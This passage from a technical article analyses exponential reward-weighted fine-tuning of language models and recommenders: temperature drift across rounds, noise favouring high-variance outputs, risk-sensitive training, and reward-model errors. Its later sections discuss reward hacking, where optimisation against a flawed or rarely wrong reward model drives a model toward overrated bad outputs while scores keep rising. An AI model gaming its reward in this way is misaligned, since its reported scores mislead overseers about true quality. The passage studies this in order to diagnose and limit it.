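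In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an image generator for goals such as small file size and aesthetic quality. Reward-weighted regression raised the rewards less effectively than policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each noise-removal step directly. One reason is that the usual training loss for these generators only approximates the log-likelihood, so weighting it doesn't exactly fit the tilted policy.

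The result is now mostly of historical interest. According to Zhu and colleagues, newer methods for image generators have returned to objectives that resemble weighted likelihood, and several of them train faster than methods that treat each noise-removal step as a decision. But the newer methods lower the probability of samples that score below average, so their success isn't evidence for using weights that are always positive.

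### What repetition does to the temperature

Suppose the developer draws new samples from the trained model, weights them by exp(r/β) again, and makes the trained model the new reference. If the first round reached its target exactly, the second multiplies that target by exp(r/β) once more:

$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{2r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

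After K rounds the exponent is Kr/β, which gives the same tilted policy that one round from the original model would target at temperature β/K. The effective temperature therefore falls with every round, even though the developer never changes β. For the four-response example with β = 1, exact rounds give the following policies.

| Rounds | Effective temperature | Probability of responses 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average reward | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original policy |
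|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.13, 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.86 | 3.63 | 0.89 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 3.97 | 0.10 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 4.59 |

A developer who monitors only the divergence from the previous policy would never see a value above 0.9 and might conclude that the model was settling down, even though it had moved almost as far from the original policy as it could. With normally distributed rewards, the gap between these two divergences keeps growing. Each round produces a divergence of s²/(2β²) from the previous policy, but after K rounds the divergence from the original policy is K²s²/(2β²). With β = s, each round's divergence is 0.5, and after ten rounds the divergence from the original policy is 50.

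Over repeated rounds, the policy converges on the highest-scoring outputs, whatever value of β the developer chose. Outputs tied for the highest score keep their original relative proportions. Repetition is therefore less worrying with a pass/fail reward, because the limit is the original model restricted to passing answers, which preserves all its different ways of solving a problem. If a reward model gives every reply a slightly different score, though, the limit is a single reply per prompt.

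Several moderate rounds need far fewer samples than a single round with a lower β that gives the same target. For normal rewards with s = 1, a single round at β = 0.25 needs roughly the 3,000 samples calculated in the previous section. Four rounds at β = 1 lead to the same target, and each can use a much smaller batch because its effective sample size is more than a third of the batch. The developer has to count the rounds and stop after four to get a final temperature of 0.25.

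Repeating the round can also help when passes are rare. At β = 1, each exact round multiplies the odds of passing by 2.7, so a model that passes 1% of the time would pass 7% of the time after two rounds and 60% after five. Shu and colleagues prove that, with exact rounds, spreading a fixed number of samples over several rounds always gives a better chance of finding a pass than drawing them all from the original model. For this model, drawing eight samples in each of five rounds gives a 99.7% chance, compared with 33% for drawing all 40 from the original model.

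This result depends heavily on the update being exact. In practice, the first eight samples will probably contain no pass, and the model learns nothing about how to pass from such a round. If this were the only prompt, the pass rate would stay near 1% until the first pass appeared, and the chance of at least one pass in 40 draws would still be about 33%. Any advantage has to come from other prompts, where the model did find passes and learned something that carries over to this one.

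Shu and colleagues tested repetition on three sizes of model. They report results from the best checkpoint of each run. The table also gives final results, taken from the last checkpoint that all the methods share. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Test and model | Untrained | GRPO: best, final | One set of samples: best, final | Refreshed samples: best, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
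| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 48.29 | 53.17, 53.12 | 54.44, 51.78 | 55.46, 54.84 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 87.72 | 90.01, 90.01 | 90.67, 90.67 | 91.69, 91.69 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 92.03 | 93.81, 93.23 | 95.12, 92.04 | 96.39, 94.37 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.39 | 90.75, 90.39 | 92.39, 91.96 | 94.13, 94.13 |

Refreshing the samples raised the best score by 1.0 to 1.7 points over training on one fixed set. It also scored higher in every row at the final checkpoint, which is better evidence than the best scores alone.

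When trained on the fixed set, the 9-billion-parameter model rose to 95.12% on GSM8K after 16,000 steps but fell back to 92.04% after 24,000, almost exactly where it started. At the final checkpoint, GRPO beat the fixed set in two of the four combinations. Exponential weighting on one set of samples therefore needs a good stopping rule, and choosing the best checkpoint by test score makes every method look somewhat better than it is. The refreshed runs used both new samples and a lower effective temperature, so we can't tell which produced the gain. Shu and colleagues also caution that they didn't give the methods equal sampling budgets.

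### Fixed, moving and averaged references

The developer can avoid compounding the tilt in each round by keeping the original model as the reference and multiplying each weight by π_ref/π_k, where π_k is the current policy that produced the samples. This is the correction for samples from another source, and it keeps the target at temperature β however many rounds follow. In the four-response example at β = 1, a model that has reached the target gives the best response a probability of 0.246 instead of 0.01, so that response's corrected weight is (0.01/0.246) × 54.6, or 2.22. The other three responses have the same corrected weight, which is Z, so further training doesn't change the model.

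As training proceeds, the policy moves further from a fixed reference, which makes the ratios more extreme. Zhu and colleagues note that the original image generator becomes a poor stand-in for the current one. Many methods therefore let the reference follow the policy, but if it follows too closely, the policy drifts as the compounding formula describes.

A slowly averaged reference is a common compromise. Suppose that after each round the reference's log-probabilities move a fraction η of the way towards the new policy's. Each round then adds ηr/β to the reference's exponent instead of r/β, and after K rounds the policy's exponent is

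$$\frac{\left(1 + (K-1)\eta\right) r}{\beta}$$

With η = 0.1, ten rounds give a tilt of 1.9/β, compared with 10/β when the reference is always the last policy. After 100 rounds the tilt is 10.9/β. Averaging slows the drift by a factor of about ten but never stops it. (Developers usually average the model's parameters instead of its log-probabilities, so this is only an approximation.)

To stop the drift, the developer needs a permanent link to the original model. Zhu and colleagues let one reference move and add a KL penalty that measures distance from the pretrained generator. To see what two such penalties do, consider maximising the reward minus β₁ times the divergence from the last policy, and minus β₀ times the divergence from the original. If the last policy is proportional to π_ref exp(t r), where t is its tilt, the best new policy has a tilt of

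$$t_{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{\beta_1 t + 1}{\beta_1 + \beta_0}$$

With β₁ = 1 and β₀ = 0.5, the tilt goes from 0 to 0.67, 1.11 and 1.41 over three rounds and levels off at 2. In general, it levels off at 1/β₀, so the final policy is the original tilted at temperature β₀. The penalty on each step, β₁, affects only how fast the policy gets there. Zhu and colleagues use a squared loss for the per-step penalty, so their method won't follow this formula exactly, but the permanent penalty still determines where the policy settles and the per-step penalty how fast. They also adjust the permanent penalty to the reward, so that it slows learning less at the start and restrains the model more later.

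They found another problem with references that follow the model too closely. With their squared loss, the model learns from the log-ratio between itself and the reference, and this signal collapses when the two are nearly identical. So they generate samples from one averaged copy of the model and use another as the reference, which lets them set separately how fast each copy follows the current model.

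### When the rounds converge

The formula with Kr/β assumes that each output has one fixed score. In longer tasks, the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards, so the target changes as the policy improves. The convergence proofs for this setting concern the original reward-weighted regression, with raw positive rewards in place of the exponential. Štrupl and colleagues show that each round then has a simple form:

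$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_n(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q_n(s,a)}{V_n(s)}$$

Here Q_n(s,a) is the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s and following policy π_n from then on. V_n(s) is its average over the actions that π_n would choose. An action with twice the average value becomes twice as likely. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the expected reward never falls between rounds and rises in any situation where the current policy still mixes better and worse actions. In the limit, the policy chooses only optimal actions.

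The proof requires that:

- all rewards are positive and bounded;
- situations and actions come from closed, bounded sets, and rewards and transitions vary continuously over them;
- the starting policy gives every action some probability, which varies continuously across actions;
- the policy can take any form, and each round uses exact expected values instead of samples.

With finitely many situations and actions, the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but it can shrink more slowly when actions are continuous.

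Shifting the rewards to make them positive preserves the optimum but can greatly slow convergence. With raw-reward weights, the best response in the four-response example reaches 87% after five rounds. If we add 10 to every score, the same policy takes 25 rounds to reach 86%, because 14 is proportionally only slightly larger than 12. Exponential weights at β = 1 reach that level in two rounds with or without the added 10.

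The theorem applies to exponential weights if each output has a fixed score, because we can then treat exp(r/β) as the reward. This reward is always positive and ranks outputs in the same order as r, so the rounds still converge on the highest-scoring output. The argument fails when scores are random, because the output with the highest average score may not have the highest average of exp(r/β).

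Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, study success conditioning, which means imitating the actions that led to success. Its update is the same as the one above. They add explicit convergence rates and relax one condition by allowing a starting policy that never takes some actions. The rounds then converge to the best policy that uses only the actions the starting policy takes, so the missing-coverage problem remains.

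For tasks with a single decision, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best reward is at most the smaller of

$$\frac{1}{\log E}\log\frac{1-D}{D\varepsilon} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}$$

D is the starting probability of the best actions, and E is the best reward divided by the second best, with all rewards scaled between 0 and 1. In the four-response example, D is 0.01 and E is 2. For ε = 0.01, the first expression gives 14 rounds, but direct calculation shows that eight are enough. When the two best rewards are almost equal, the first expression becomes very large and the second gives the better limit.

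For tasks with many steps, the guarantee is much weaker. The number of rounds grows as (1/ε) to the power p, where p depends on the problem. If each later step's reward counts for 90% of the previous one's, and the best available action is worth at least half the maximum from the start, Brun and Sun's simplest formula gives p of about 98, so the bound is useless in practice. They acknowledge that p can be arbitrarily large, and that these are worst cases and typical problems may need far fewer rounds. They also see a benefit in slow convergence, because the policy changes gradually and keeps some probability on every action it started with, so it can keep learning from its own samples.

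Neither proof covers a neural network trained on a finite batch. Štrupl and colleagues expect that the most anyone could prove for approximate policies is convergence to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

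## When the reward is noisy or depends on luck

So far we have assumed that each output has one fixed score, but many real scores change when we measure them again. A program runs slightly faster one time than the next, a user rates the same film differently on different days, and a good move in a card game loses if the wrong card comes up. A reward model's fixed errors are different, because they recur every time it scores the same output. With exponential weights, randomness that changes with each measurement does not average out, even over a large sample.

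### Why exponential weights favour variance

Suppose one response always scores 0.6, while another is a gamble that scores 1 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 0.5. At β = 2, the steady response has a weight of 1.35. The gamble's weight is 1.65 or 1, which averages 1.32, slightly less than the steady response's. At β = 0.2, the steady response has a weight of 20.1. The gamble's weight is 148.4 or 1, which averages 74.7, or 3.7 times the steady response's. The gamble has the higher average weight whenever β is below about 1.2.

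This is a case of Jensen's inequality. If a function curves upwards, its average over a varying quantity is larger than its value at the average of that quantity. For the exponential weight, this means

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\right] \ge \exp\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta}\right)$$

with equality only if the score never varies. A lucky score adds more weight than an equally unlucky one removes.

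If the reference policy gives each response half the time, weighted fine-tuning at β = 0.2 produces a policy that picks the gamble 79% of the time. This lowers the average reward from 0.55 to 0.52. But Chidambaram and colleagues prove that with exact rewards, the tilted policy always does at least as well as the reference.

Random scores also make weighted fine-tuning and KL-regularised reinforcement learning produce different policies. The KL-regularised objective contains the average reward, so its optimum is proportional to π_ref exp(E[r]/β), which picks the steady response 62% of the time. The squared loss from the previous section leads to the same policy, because minimising squared error against a noisy value fits its average. Weighted fine-tuning favours variance because it exponentiates each score before averaging.

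Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ multiplies an output's average weight by exp(σ²/(2β²)). With σ = 0.5, this factor is 1.1 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.25 and about 270,000 at β = 0.1.

When every output has the same amount of noise, the factor is the same for all of them and cancels out of the target. The noise still reduces the effective sample size, which depends on the variance of the recorded rewards. If the true rewards have spread s, that variance is s² + σ². With s, σ and β all equal to 1, the noise cuts the effective size of 1,000 samples from 368 to 135. The noise also inflates the weighted average of the recorded rewards. Weighting raises the average by (s² + σ²)/β, or 2 points here, but only one of those points would remain if the developer scored the same outputs again.

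### Averaging before exponentiating

A developer who can score an output several times should average the scores before exponentiating. The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m, so the extra factor falls to exp(σ²/(2mβ²)). With σ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, four scores reduce it from 7.4 to 1.6, and sixteen reduce it to 1.1. Halving β requires four times as many scores to keep the factor the same.

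For the steady response and the gamble at β = 0.2, averaging has the following effect.

| Scores averaged | Gamble's weight relative to the steady response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.74 |
| No limit | 0.61 |

The order of averaging and exponentiating matters, because exponentiating each score and then averaging the weights gives a ratio of 3.7 no matter how many scores there are. Averaging also requires a scorer the developer can rerun, but a log usually holds only one rating per user per film.

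### Exponential utility and optimism about chance

We can express the average weight in units of reward as

$$U_\beta = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

U is the fixed score that would earn the same average weight. For the gamble, U is 0.56 at β = 2, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 0.2. It approaches the average score as β grows and the best possible score as β falls to zero. A negative β reverses the preference, so U approaches the worst possible score as β rises to zero.

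Decision theorists call this exponential utility. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, trace its use as a training objective to Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper on risk-sensitive Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step decisions whose outcomes depend on chance. Developers worried about rare harmful outputs want a policy that avoids risk instead. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train on the average over the worst fraction of responses.

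Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* how treating rewards as evidence leads to the same preference for risk. As in the Bayesian reading of the tilted policy, exp(r) is the probability that a step counts as optimal. The method assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions were probably taken. This works well in a deterministic environment, but when outcomes depend on chance, assuming success also changes the inferred odds of the chance events. In the gamble at β = 0.2, the inferred probability that the coin landed on the winning side is 148.4/149.4, or 99.3%, although the coin is fair.

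*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the resulting value of an action with a temperature:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\exp\left(\frac{V(s')}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s′) is the value of the situation s′ that follows. The second term is the exponential utility of what happens next. Levine points out that one very good outcome can dominate this term even if the likely outcomes are terrible. The economics survey describes this optimism as an artifact of exact inference, because the agent in effect assumes it can influence chance events.

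The remedy is to let the inference change only the probabilities of the actions, while the environment's true odds stay as they are. The value of the next situation is then simply averaged using those odds, and the gamble is worth 0.5 again.

Weighted fine-tuning on whole episodes doesn't include this remedy. An episode's weight is exp(total reward/β), whether the reward came from good decisions or good luck, so training also copies the actions in lucky episodes. Independent noise adds up over an episode. With 100 steps and noise with standard deviation 0.1 per step, the total has a noise variance of 1, which multiplies the average weight by 7.4 at β = 0.5. Chidambaram and colleagues, who extend their method to sequences of recommendations, acknowledge that the variance grows with length and suggest controlling it with the temperature or by standardising the totals. This makes the weights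 less extreme, but it doesn't separate luck from skill. Replacing the observed return in the exponent with an estimate of the average return would separate them, to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

### When one excellent result is enough

Developers sometimes want a policy to prefer outliers. If a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, the proof is valuable because it will still be correct when someone checks it again. Here the scorer is reliable, and luck affects only which output the model produces.

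Jiang and colleagues apply this idea to maths problems. They measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but can make a model's solutions so alike that pass@k stalls or falls for large k. Their method, risk-sensitive GRPO, maximises the exponential utility of the reward over the model's own attempts. It changes only the advantage, the number that multiplies each attempt's update:

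$$A(y) = \beta\left(\frac{\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{\text{average of } \exp(r/\beta) \text{ over the group}} - 1\right)$$

Subtracting 1 makes the advantage negative for attempts with below-average weight, so unlike weighted fine-tuning, this method can directly lower the probability of bad attempts. These experiments used no KL penalty, so the tilted policy wasn't the method's target. For a pass/fail reward, both this objective and the ordinary one are highest when the model always passes, but they differ in which prompts they emphasise, as a group of 16 attempts shows.

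| Passes out of 16 | Ordinary advantage: pass, failure | Risk-sensitive advantage at β = 0.5: pass, failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94, −0.06 | 2.14, −0.14 |
| 8 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.38, −0.38 |
| 15 | 0.06, −0.94 | 0.03, −0.43 |

A rare pass on a hard prompt gets more than twice the usual weight, and a rare failure on an easy prompt gets less than half.

Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem with 100 possible actions. The best action earned 1.0, and the policy started out concentrated around another that earned 0.6. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while risk-sensitive training reached 1.0 at temperatures of 0.25 and below. Jiang and colleagues also prove that an ordinary update can lower the probability of the best action when a merely good one is much more common. The risk-sensitive update always raises it if the temperature β is below Δ/log(1/p), where Δ is the gap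 between the best and second-best rewards and p is the current probability of the best action. In the four-response example, Δ is 2 and p is 0.01, so β has to be below 0.43. Very low temperatures slow learning, however, because beyond some point the steps towards the best action get smaller. The proof uses exact averages over all actions, so it doesn't apply to a batch that lacks the best action.

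The main experiments used five language models, trained with 16 attempts per prompt and tested on six maths benchmarks. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@32, in percent, for five of the model and training data combinations. All risk-sensitive runs in the table use β = 0.5.

| Model, training problems | Untrained | GRPO | Risk-sensitive GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7, 30.5 | 21.4, 37.5 | 21.3, 42.0 |
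| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9, 28.7 | 26.6, 45.3 | 28.6, 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9, 28.7 | 24.5, 40.0 | 26.4, 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 4.9, 28.7 | 23.7, 41.8 | 24.8, 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8, 38.4 | 27.7, 48.1 | 30.3, 53.1 |

Risk-sensitive GRPO raised pass@32 by 1.6 to 5.0 points over GRPO, and pass@1 stayed level or rose. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each, so small differences on any one of them mean little, but the direction was consistent. Some methods designed for pass@k scored higher on it. One reached a pass@32 of 51.0% with the 7-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, although its pass@1 was 2.4 points lower than that of risk-sensitive GRPO.

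At lower temperatures, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average reward rose more slowly. Jiang and colleagues chose β = 0.5 as the best compromise. Changing β during training did not improve pass@1 further. With hundreds of attempts per problem, two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, still did no better than before training. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting one.

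Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) go further in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* and care only about the single best output. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model on one problem and returns the best solution it finds. Training again maximises exponential utility, this time with a KL penalty. Each run costs about $500 and has 50 training steps, with 512 attempts per step in eight groups of 64. Every group starts from an earlier solution, and the selection favours promising solutions without neglecting the rest.

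A constant temperature β was hard to set. Training became unstable if β was too low early on, and the advantages vanished if it was too high later, when improvements were smaller. So Yuksekgonul and colleagues choose β separately for each starting solution. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, the rule sets β so that the KL divergence of the group's weights from equal weights is log 2.

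This rule limits how concentrated the weights can get. For roughly normal rewards, β is about 0.85 times the group's standard deviation, and the large-sample formula gives an effective sample size of 16 out of 64. A single attempt can hold at most 31% of the group's weight, however far ahead of the others it is. But the rule responds to any spread in the scores, so once the real differences in a group are smaller than the measurement error, β keeps falling until noise determines the weights.

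Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time. The task was a competition to write a fast GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Each figure is the best running time found in a single run.

| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions? | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Yes | 1,203 |
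| Exponential, constant β = 0.5 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training (best of 25,600) | No | 5,352 |

On the kernel problem, where the best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds, starting from earlier solutions made the biggest difference. The exponential objective barely helped without those starting points, but with them it cut the best time by 39% compared with training on the average reward. These results come from one problem, and the best result of a single run depends a lot on luck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also concede that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

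On the other problems, the full method did best where the score was exact or where hidden tests confirmed it. It lowered the best known upper bound for a number-theory problem posed by Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876, which anyone can verify by evaluating the function it found. Sampling 25,600 solutions without training also beat the old bound, reaching 0.380906. The full method would have won two past programming contests, according to the official scoring. On a second inequality problem, its bound of 0.959 fell short of the existing 0.961.

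Running times are noisier, and the best of 25,600 timings tends to be a lucky one, so pursuing a high score in this way is worthwhile only if the score holds up when measured again. For two chips in the kernel competition, a server problem kept Yuksekgonul and colleagues from submitting to the official leaderboard, so they timed the chosen kernel ten times themselves. On one chip it averaged 914 microseconds, against 1,039 for the best human entry, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. In another competition, they tested kernels on three rented machines with the same type of chip. A different kernel was fastest on each machine, and none beat the best human entry by a statistically significant margin.

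### Training recommenders on noisy ratings

Chidambaram and colleagues, whose recommender study compared exponential weights with plain ratings, also make the most explicit attempt to account for noise. They assume that each recorded reward is the item's true value plus one error. For a given user history, the errors are independent, average zero, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with spread σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true reward V of the trained policy then satisfies

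$$V(\pi) \ge V(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - 2\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{2|A|}{\delta}}$$

where |A| is the number of items. The proof takes three steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, no error is larger than ε = σ√(2 log(2|A|/δ)). The tilted policy has at least as high an average recorded reward as the reference policy. Converting recorded rewards to true ones costs at most ε for each policy, or 2ε in total.

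The possible loss grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the catalogue size, which Chidambaram and colleagues present as an advantage for large catalogues. With σ of half a star and δ = 0.05, it is 4.9 stars for a catalogue of 3,706 films and only 5.9 for one of 695,762 books. But both figures exceed the four-star difference between the lowest and highest ratings, so the guarantee doesn't rule out even the worst outcome.

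A second bound depends on the temperature β. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the loss is at most R(exp(2ε/β) − 1). For the film catalogue with R = 5, guaranteeing a loss below half a star requires β of at least 51. At that temperature, a five-star rating gets only 8% more weight than a one-star rating, so training would change almost nothing. Chidambaram and colleagues say that the bound can be very loose and recommend tuning β on held-out data.

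Both bounds treat each error as fixed once recorded. If users rate the same item many times with fresh noise, the item's average weight equals the weight for a single reward between the true average and that average plus σ²/(2β). By the same reasoning, the loss is at most σ²/(2β), whatever the size of the catalogue. If σ is half a star and β = 0.5, this limit is a quarter of a star, and a larger β lowers it. The limit assumes that every item has many ratings from similar users.

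The experiments used two sets of film ratings (MovieLens 1M and 20M), Amazon book ratings and Netflix's own data. Chidambaram and colleagues compared exponential weighting with PPO and with an online version of DPO, in which the model generated two items and a learned reward model picked the better one. The table gives the change in the ranking score for the top ten items, then the change in the reward model's average score. Both are relative to the imitation model, except for Netflix, where they are relative to linear weighting.

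| Dataset | Exponential weights | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | +12.3%, −4.5% | −76.8%, +15.8% | −93.0%, −12.8% |
| MovieLens 20M | +9.1%, +3.3% | −33.6%, +0.4% | −88.8%, +17.7% |
| Amazon Books | +8.5%, +1.3% | −71.3%, +4.0% | −97.6%, +13.5% |
| Netflix | +106.2%, +17.3% | −4.9%, +13.4% | −99.3%, +19.2% |

Chidambaram and colleagues attribute the collapse of PPO and DPO to reward hacking, but that can explain only some of the runs. The reward model was poor. On MovieLens 1M, its mean squared error was 1.22, compared with 0.92 for predicting each film's average rating. In several cases its score rose as the rankings got much worse, which is a sign of reward hacking. But DPO lowered both the reward model's score and the ranking score on MovieLens 1M, and PPO lost a third of its ranking score on MovieLens 20M while the reward model's score hardly moved, so something else must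 have gone wrong in those runs. The comparison also doesn't show that exponential weights would beat PPO with a good reward model, and Chidambaram and colleagues expect PPO and DPO to do better with one.

Chidambaram and colleagues also varied the temperature, β, on the three public datasets. All five ranking measures peaked at a β of about 0.5 to 1.0 and fell on either side, with either the best training epoch or the last. A five-star rating counts 7.4 times as much as a four-star one at a β of 0.5, and 2.7 times as much at 1.0. The measures decline at high temperatures because the weights become nearly equal and training reverts to imitation. Chidambaram and colleagues attribute the decline at low temperatures to noise. It could equally come from a smaller effective sample, because a very low β discards nearly everything except the five-star ratings. Adding artificial noise to the ratings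 and checking whether the peak moves would help to separate the two explanations.

The tests can't measure the harm from favoring items with high-variance ratings, because they count only cases where the user rated the held-out item at least 4.5. Suppose everyone gives one film four stars, while another gets five stars from half its viewers and two from the rest. The second film has a lower average rating, 3.5, but at β = 0.5 its average weight is 3.7 times as large. This helps if the model can tell who will love the film. Otherwise, many users will get a film they dislike, and the ranking score won't reflect this because the tests exclude two-star ratings, along with every rating of the first film.

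Chidambaram and colleagues claim that their method is "immune to reward hacking" because it doesn't use a learned reward model. This is true of one kind of reward hacking. Training uses only scores that users gave, so the model can't learn to favor items that a reward model overrates. But a logged reward can be a poor proxy for what a user values because of accidental clicks, clickbait or an item's position on the page, all of which Chidambaram and colleagues mention. If the top position adds half a point to every item's recorded reward, then at β = 0.5 an item shown there gets 2.7 times the weight of an equally good item elsewhere. Collecting more clicks doesn't correct this, because the top position adds the same half point every time.

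## When the reward model is wrong about its highest scores

A reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same answer. If it overrates a confident wrong answer, averaging several of its scores for that answer won't correct the error.

### How an error changes the target

Write the proxy reward as r̂(y) = r(y) + e(y), where r is the true reward and e is an error that never changes for a given output. Weighting samples by exp(r̂/β) then gives the target

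$$\hat\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\left(\frac{e(y)}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \pi^*(y)\exp\left(\frac{e(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π* is the tilted policy for the true reward. An error of e in an output's reward multiplies its probability under π* by exp(e/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If every output to a prompt has the same error, rescaling cancels the factor. Overrating an output by one point multiplies its probability relative to a correctly scored output by about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

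Overrating an output multiplies its weight, and underrating it by the same amount divides its weight by the same factor. Underrating usually does less harm, because at worst the output disappears and other good ones remain, while an overrated output can take nearly all the probability.

Suppose the fourth response in the running example, which scores 4, has a true reward of 0. The true rewards are then 0, 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model gives the wrong score to 1% of the reference policy's outputs.

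| β | Average score | Average true reward | True reward if trained on correct scores | Probability of the fourth response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 3.63 | 0.18 | 1.31 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.89 | 99.8% |

Moderate weighting helps despite the error, because it also promotes the second and third responses, which are in fact good. The true reward peaks near β = 1 and falls below the untrained model's 0.33 once β is under about 0.6. The average score in the table keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who looks only at scores sees steady progress.

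The position of the peak follows from a general property of exponential weighting. As 1/β increases, the average true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \hat r)$$

where the average and the covariance are both taken over the tilted policy's own outputs. Stronger weighting helps for as long as the higher-scoring outputs in that policy tend to be the better ones. Among reference outputs, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.80, which would pass for a good reward model. Under the tilted policy it is −0.05 at β = 1 and −0.69 at β = 0.5. The reward model is the same throughout, but the outputs it ranks correctly have become less common.

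*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through a similar example with five outputs and two flawed proxies. The first proxy overrates the two rarest outputs, which make up 3.5% and 0.5% of the base policy. As β decreases, tilting by this proxy raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, at a β of about 0.17, and then lowers it to 0.40 at β = 0.05. The second proxy gives 0.9 to the most common output, whose true reward is zero. The covariance between proxy and true reward is then negative under the base policy, and tilting lowers the average true reward at every temperature. Unlike the first proxy's errors, this one is easy to find, because it affects half of all ordinary samples.

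### Errors too rare to show in an average

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study the rare kind with a simple model. Good outputs are worth 0 and score 0. A small share ε of the reference policy's outputs are bad. They are worth −1, but the scorer gives them a positive score γ. After exponential weighting, the share of bad outputs is

$$\hat\pi(\text{bad}) = \frac{\varepsilon\exp(\gamma/\beta)}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\exp(\gamma/\beta)}$$

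Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above the good ones. With weights of exp(reward/β), bad outputs get 0.7% of the total weight at β = 1, 29% at β = 1/3 and 75% at β = 1/4. If the reward model had correctly scored them about 1 point below the good ones, they would get only 0.002% at β = 1/4.

Bad outputs reach half of the total weight at β = γ/log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.29 here. This temperature depends only logarithmically on how rare bad outputs are, so their rarity protects much less than one might expect. If one output in a million were bad, the temperature would fall only to 0.14.

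This scorer is exactly right on 99.9% of ordinary samples. The rest are bad outputs, each with an error of 3 points, so the average error is 0.003 and the mean squared error is 0.009. Those averages count a bad output once, but the weights at β = 1/4 count it 2,981 times. Someone who reviews 100 ordinary outputs has a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones. Wahi adds that a judge can come to agree better with reference labels on ordinary examples while still making a small class of mistakes that optimisation will find.

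A small KL divergence limits the damage when errors are bounded. If all errors lie within a range of width M, the average overrating can rise by at most M√(KL/2), which Wahi derives from a standard inequality. In the example M is 3, so keeping the rise below 0.3 points requires a KL divergence under 0.02. At β = 1/4 the divergence is 4.6 and the bound is more than 4 points, although no single error exceeds 3.

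With a finite batch, the damage also depends on how the developer normalises the weights. In a batch of 10,000 prompts with eight samples each, about 80 of the 80,000 samples are bad. Under plain exp(r̂/β) weights at β = 1/4, those 80 hold 75% of the total weight, as the formula predicts. If the developer divides by each prompt's estimated Z, every prompt gets the same total weight. A bad sample can then only take weight from other samples for the same prompt, so the 80 hold about 0.8% of the total.

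That protection weakens when training is repeated. Suppose the model learns what the bad outputs have in common, fits each round exactly, and generates the samples for the next. Bad outputs make up 0.8% of the total after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four.

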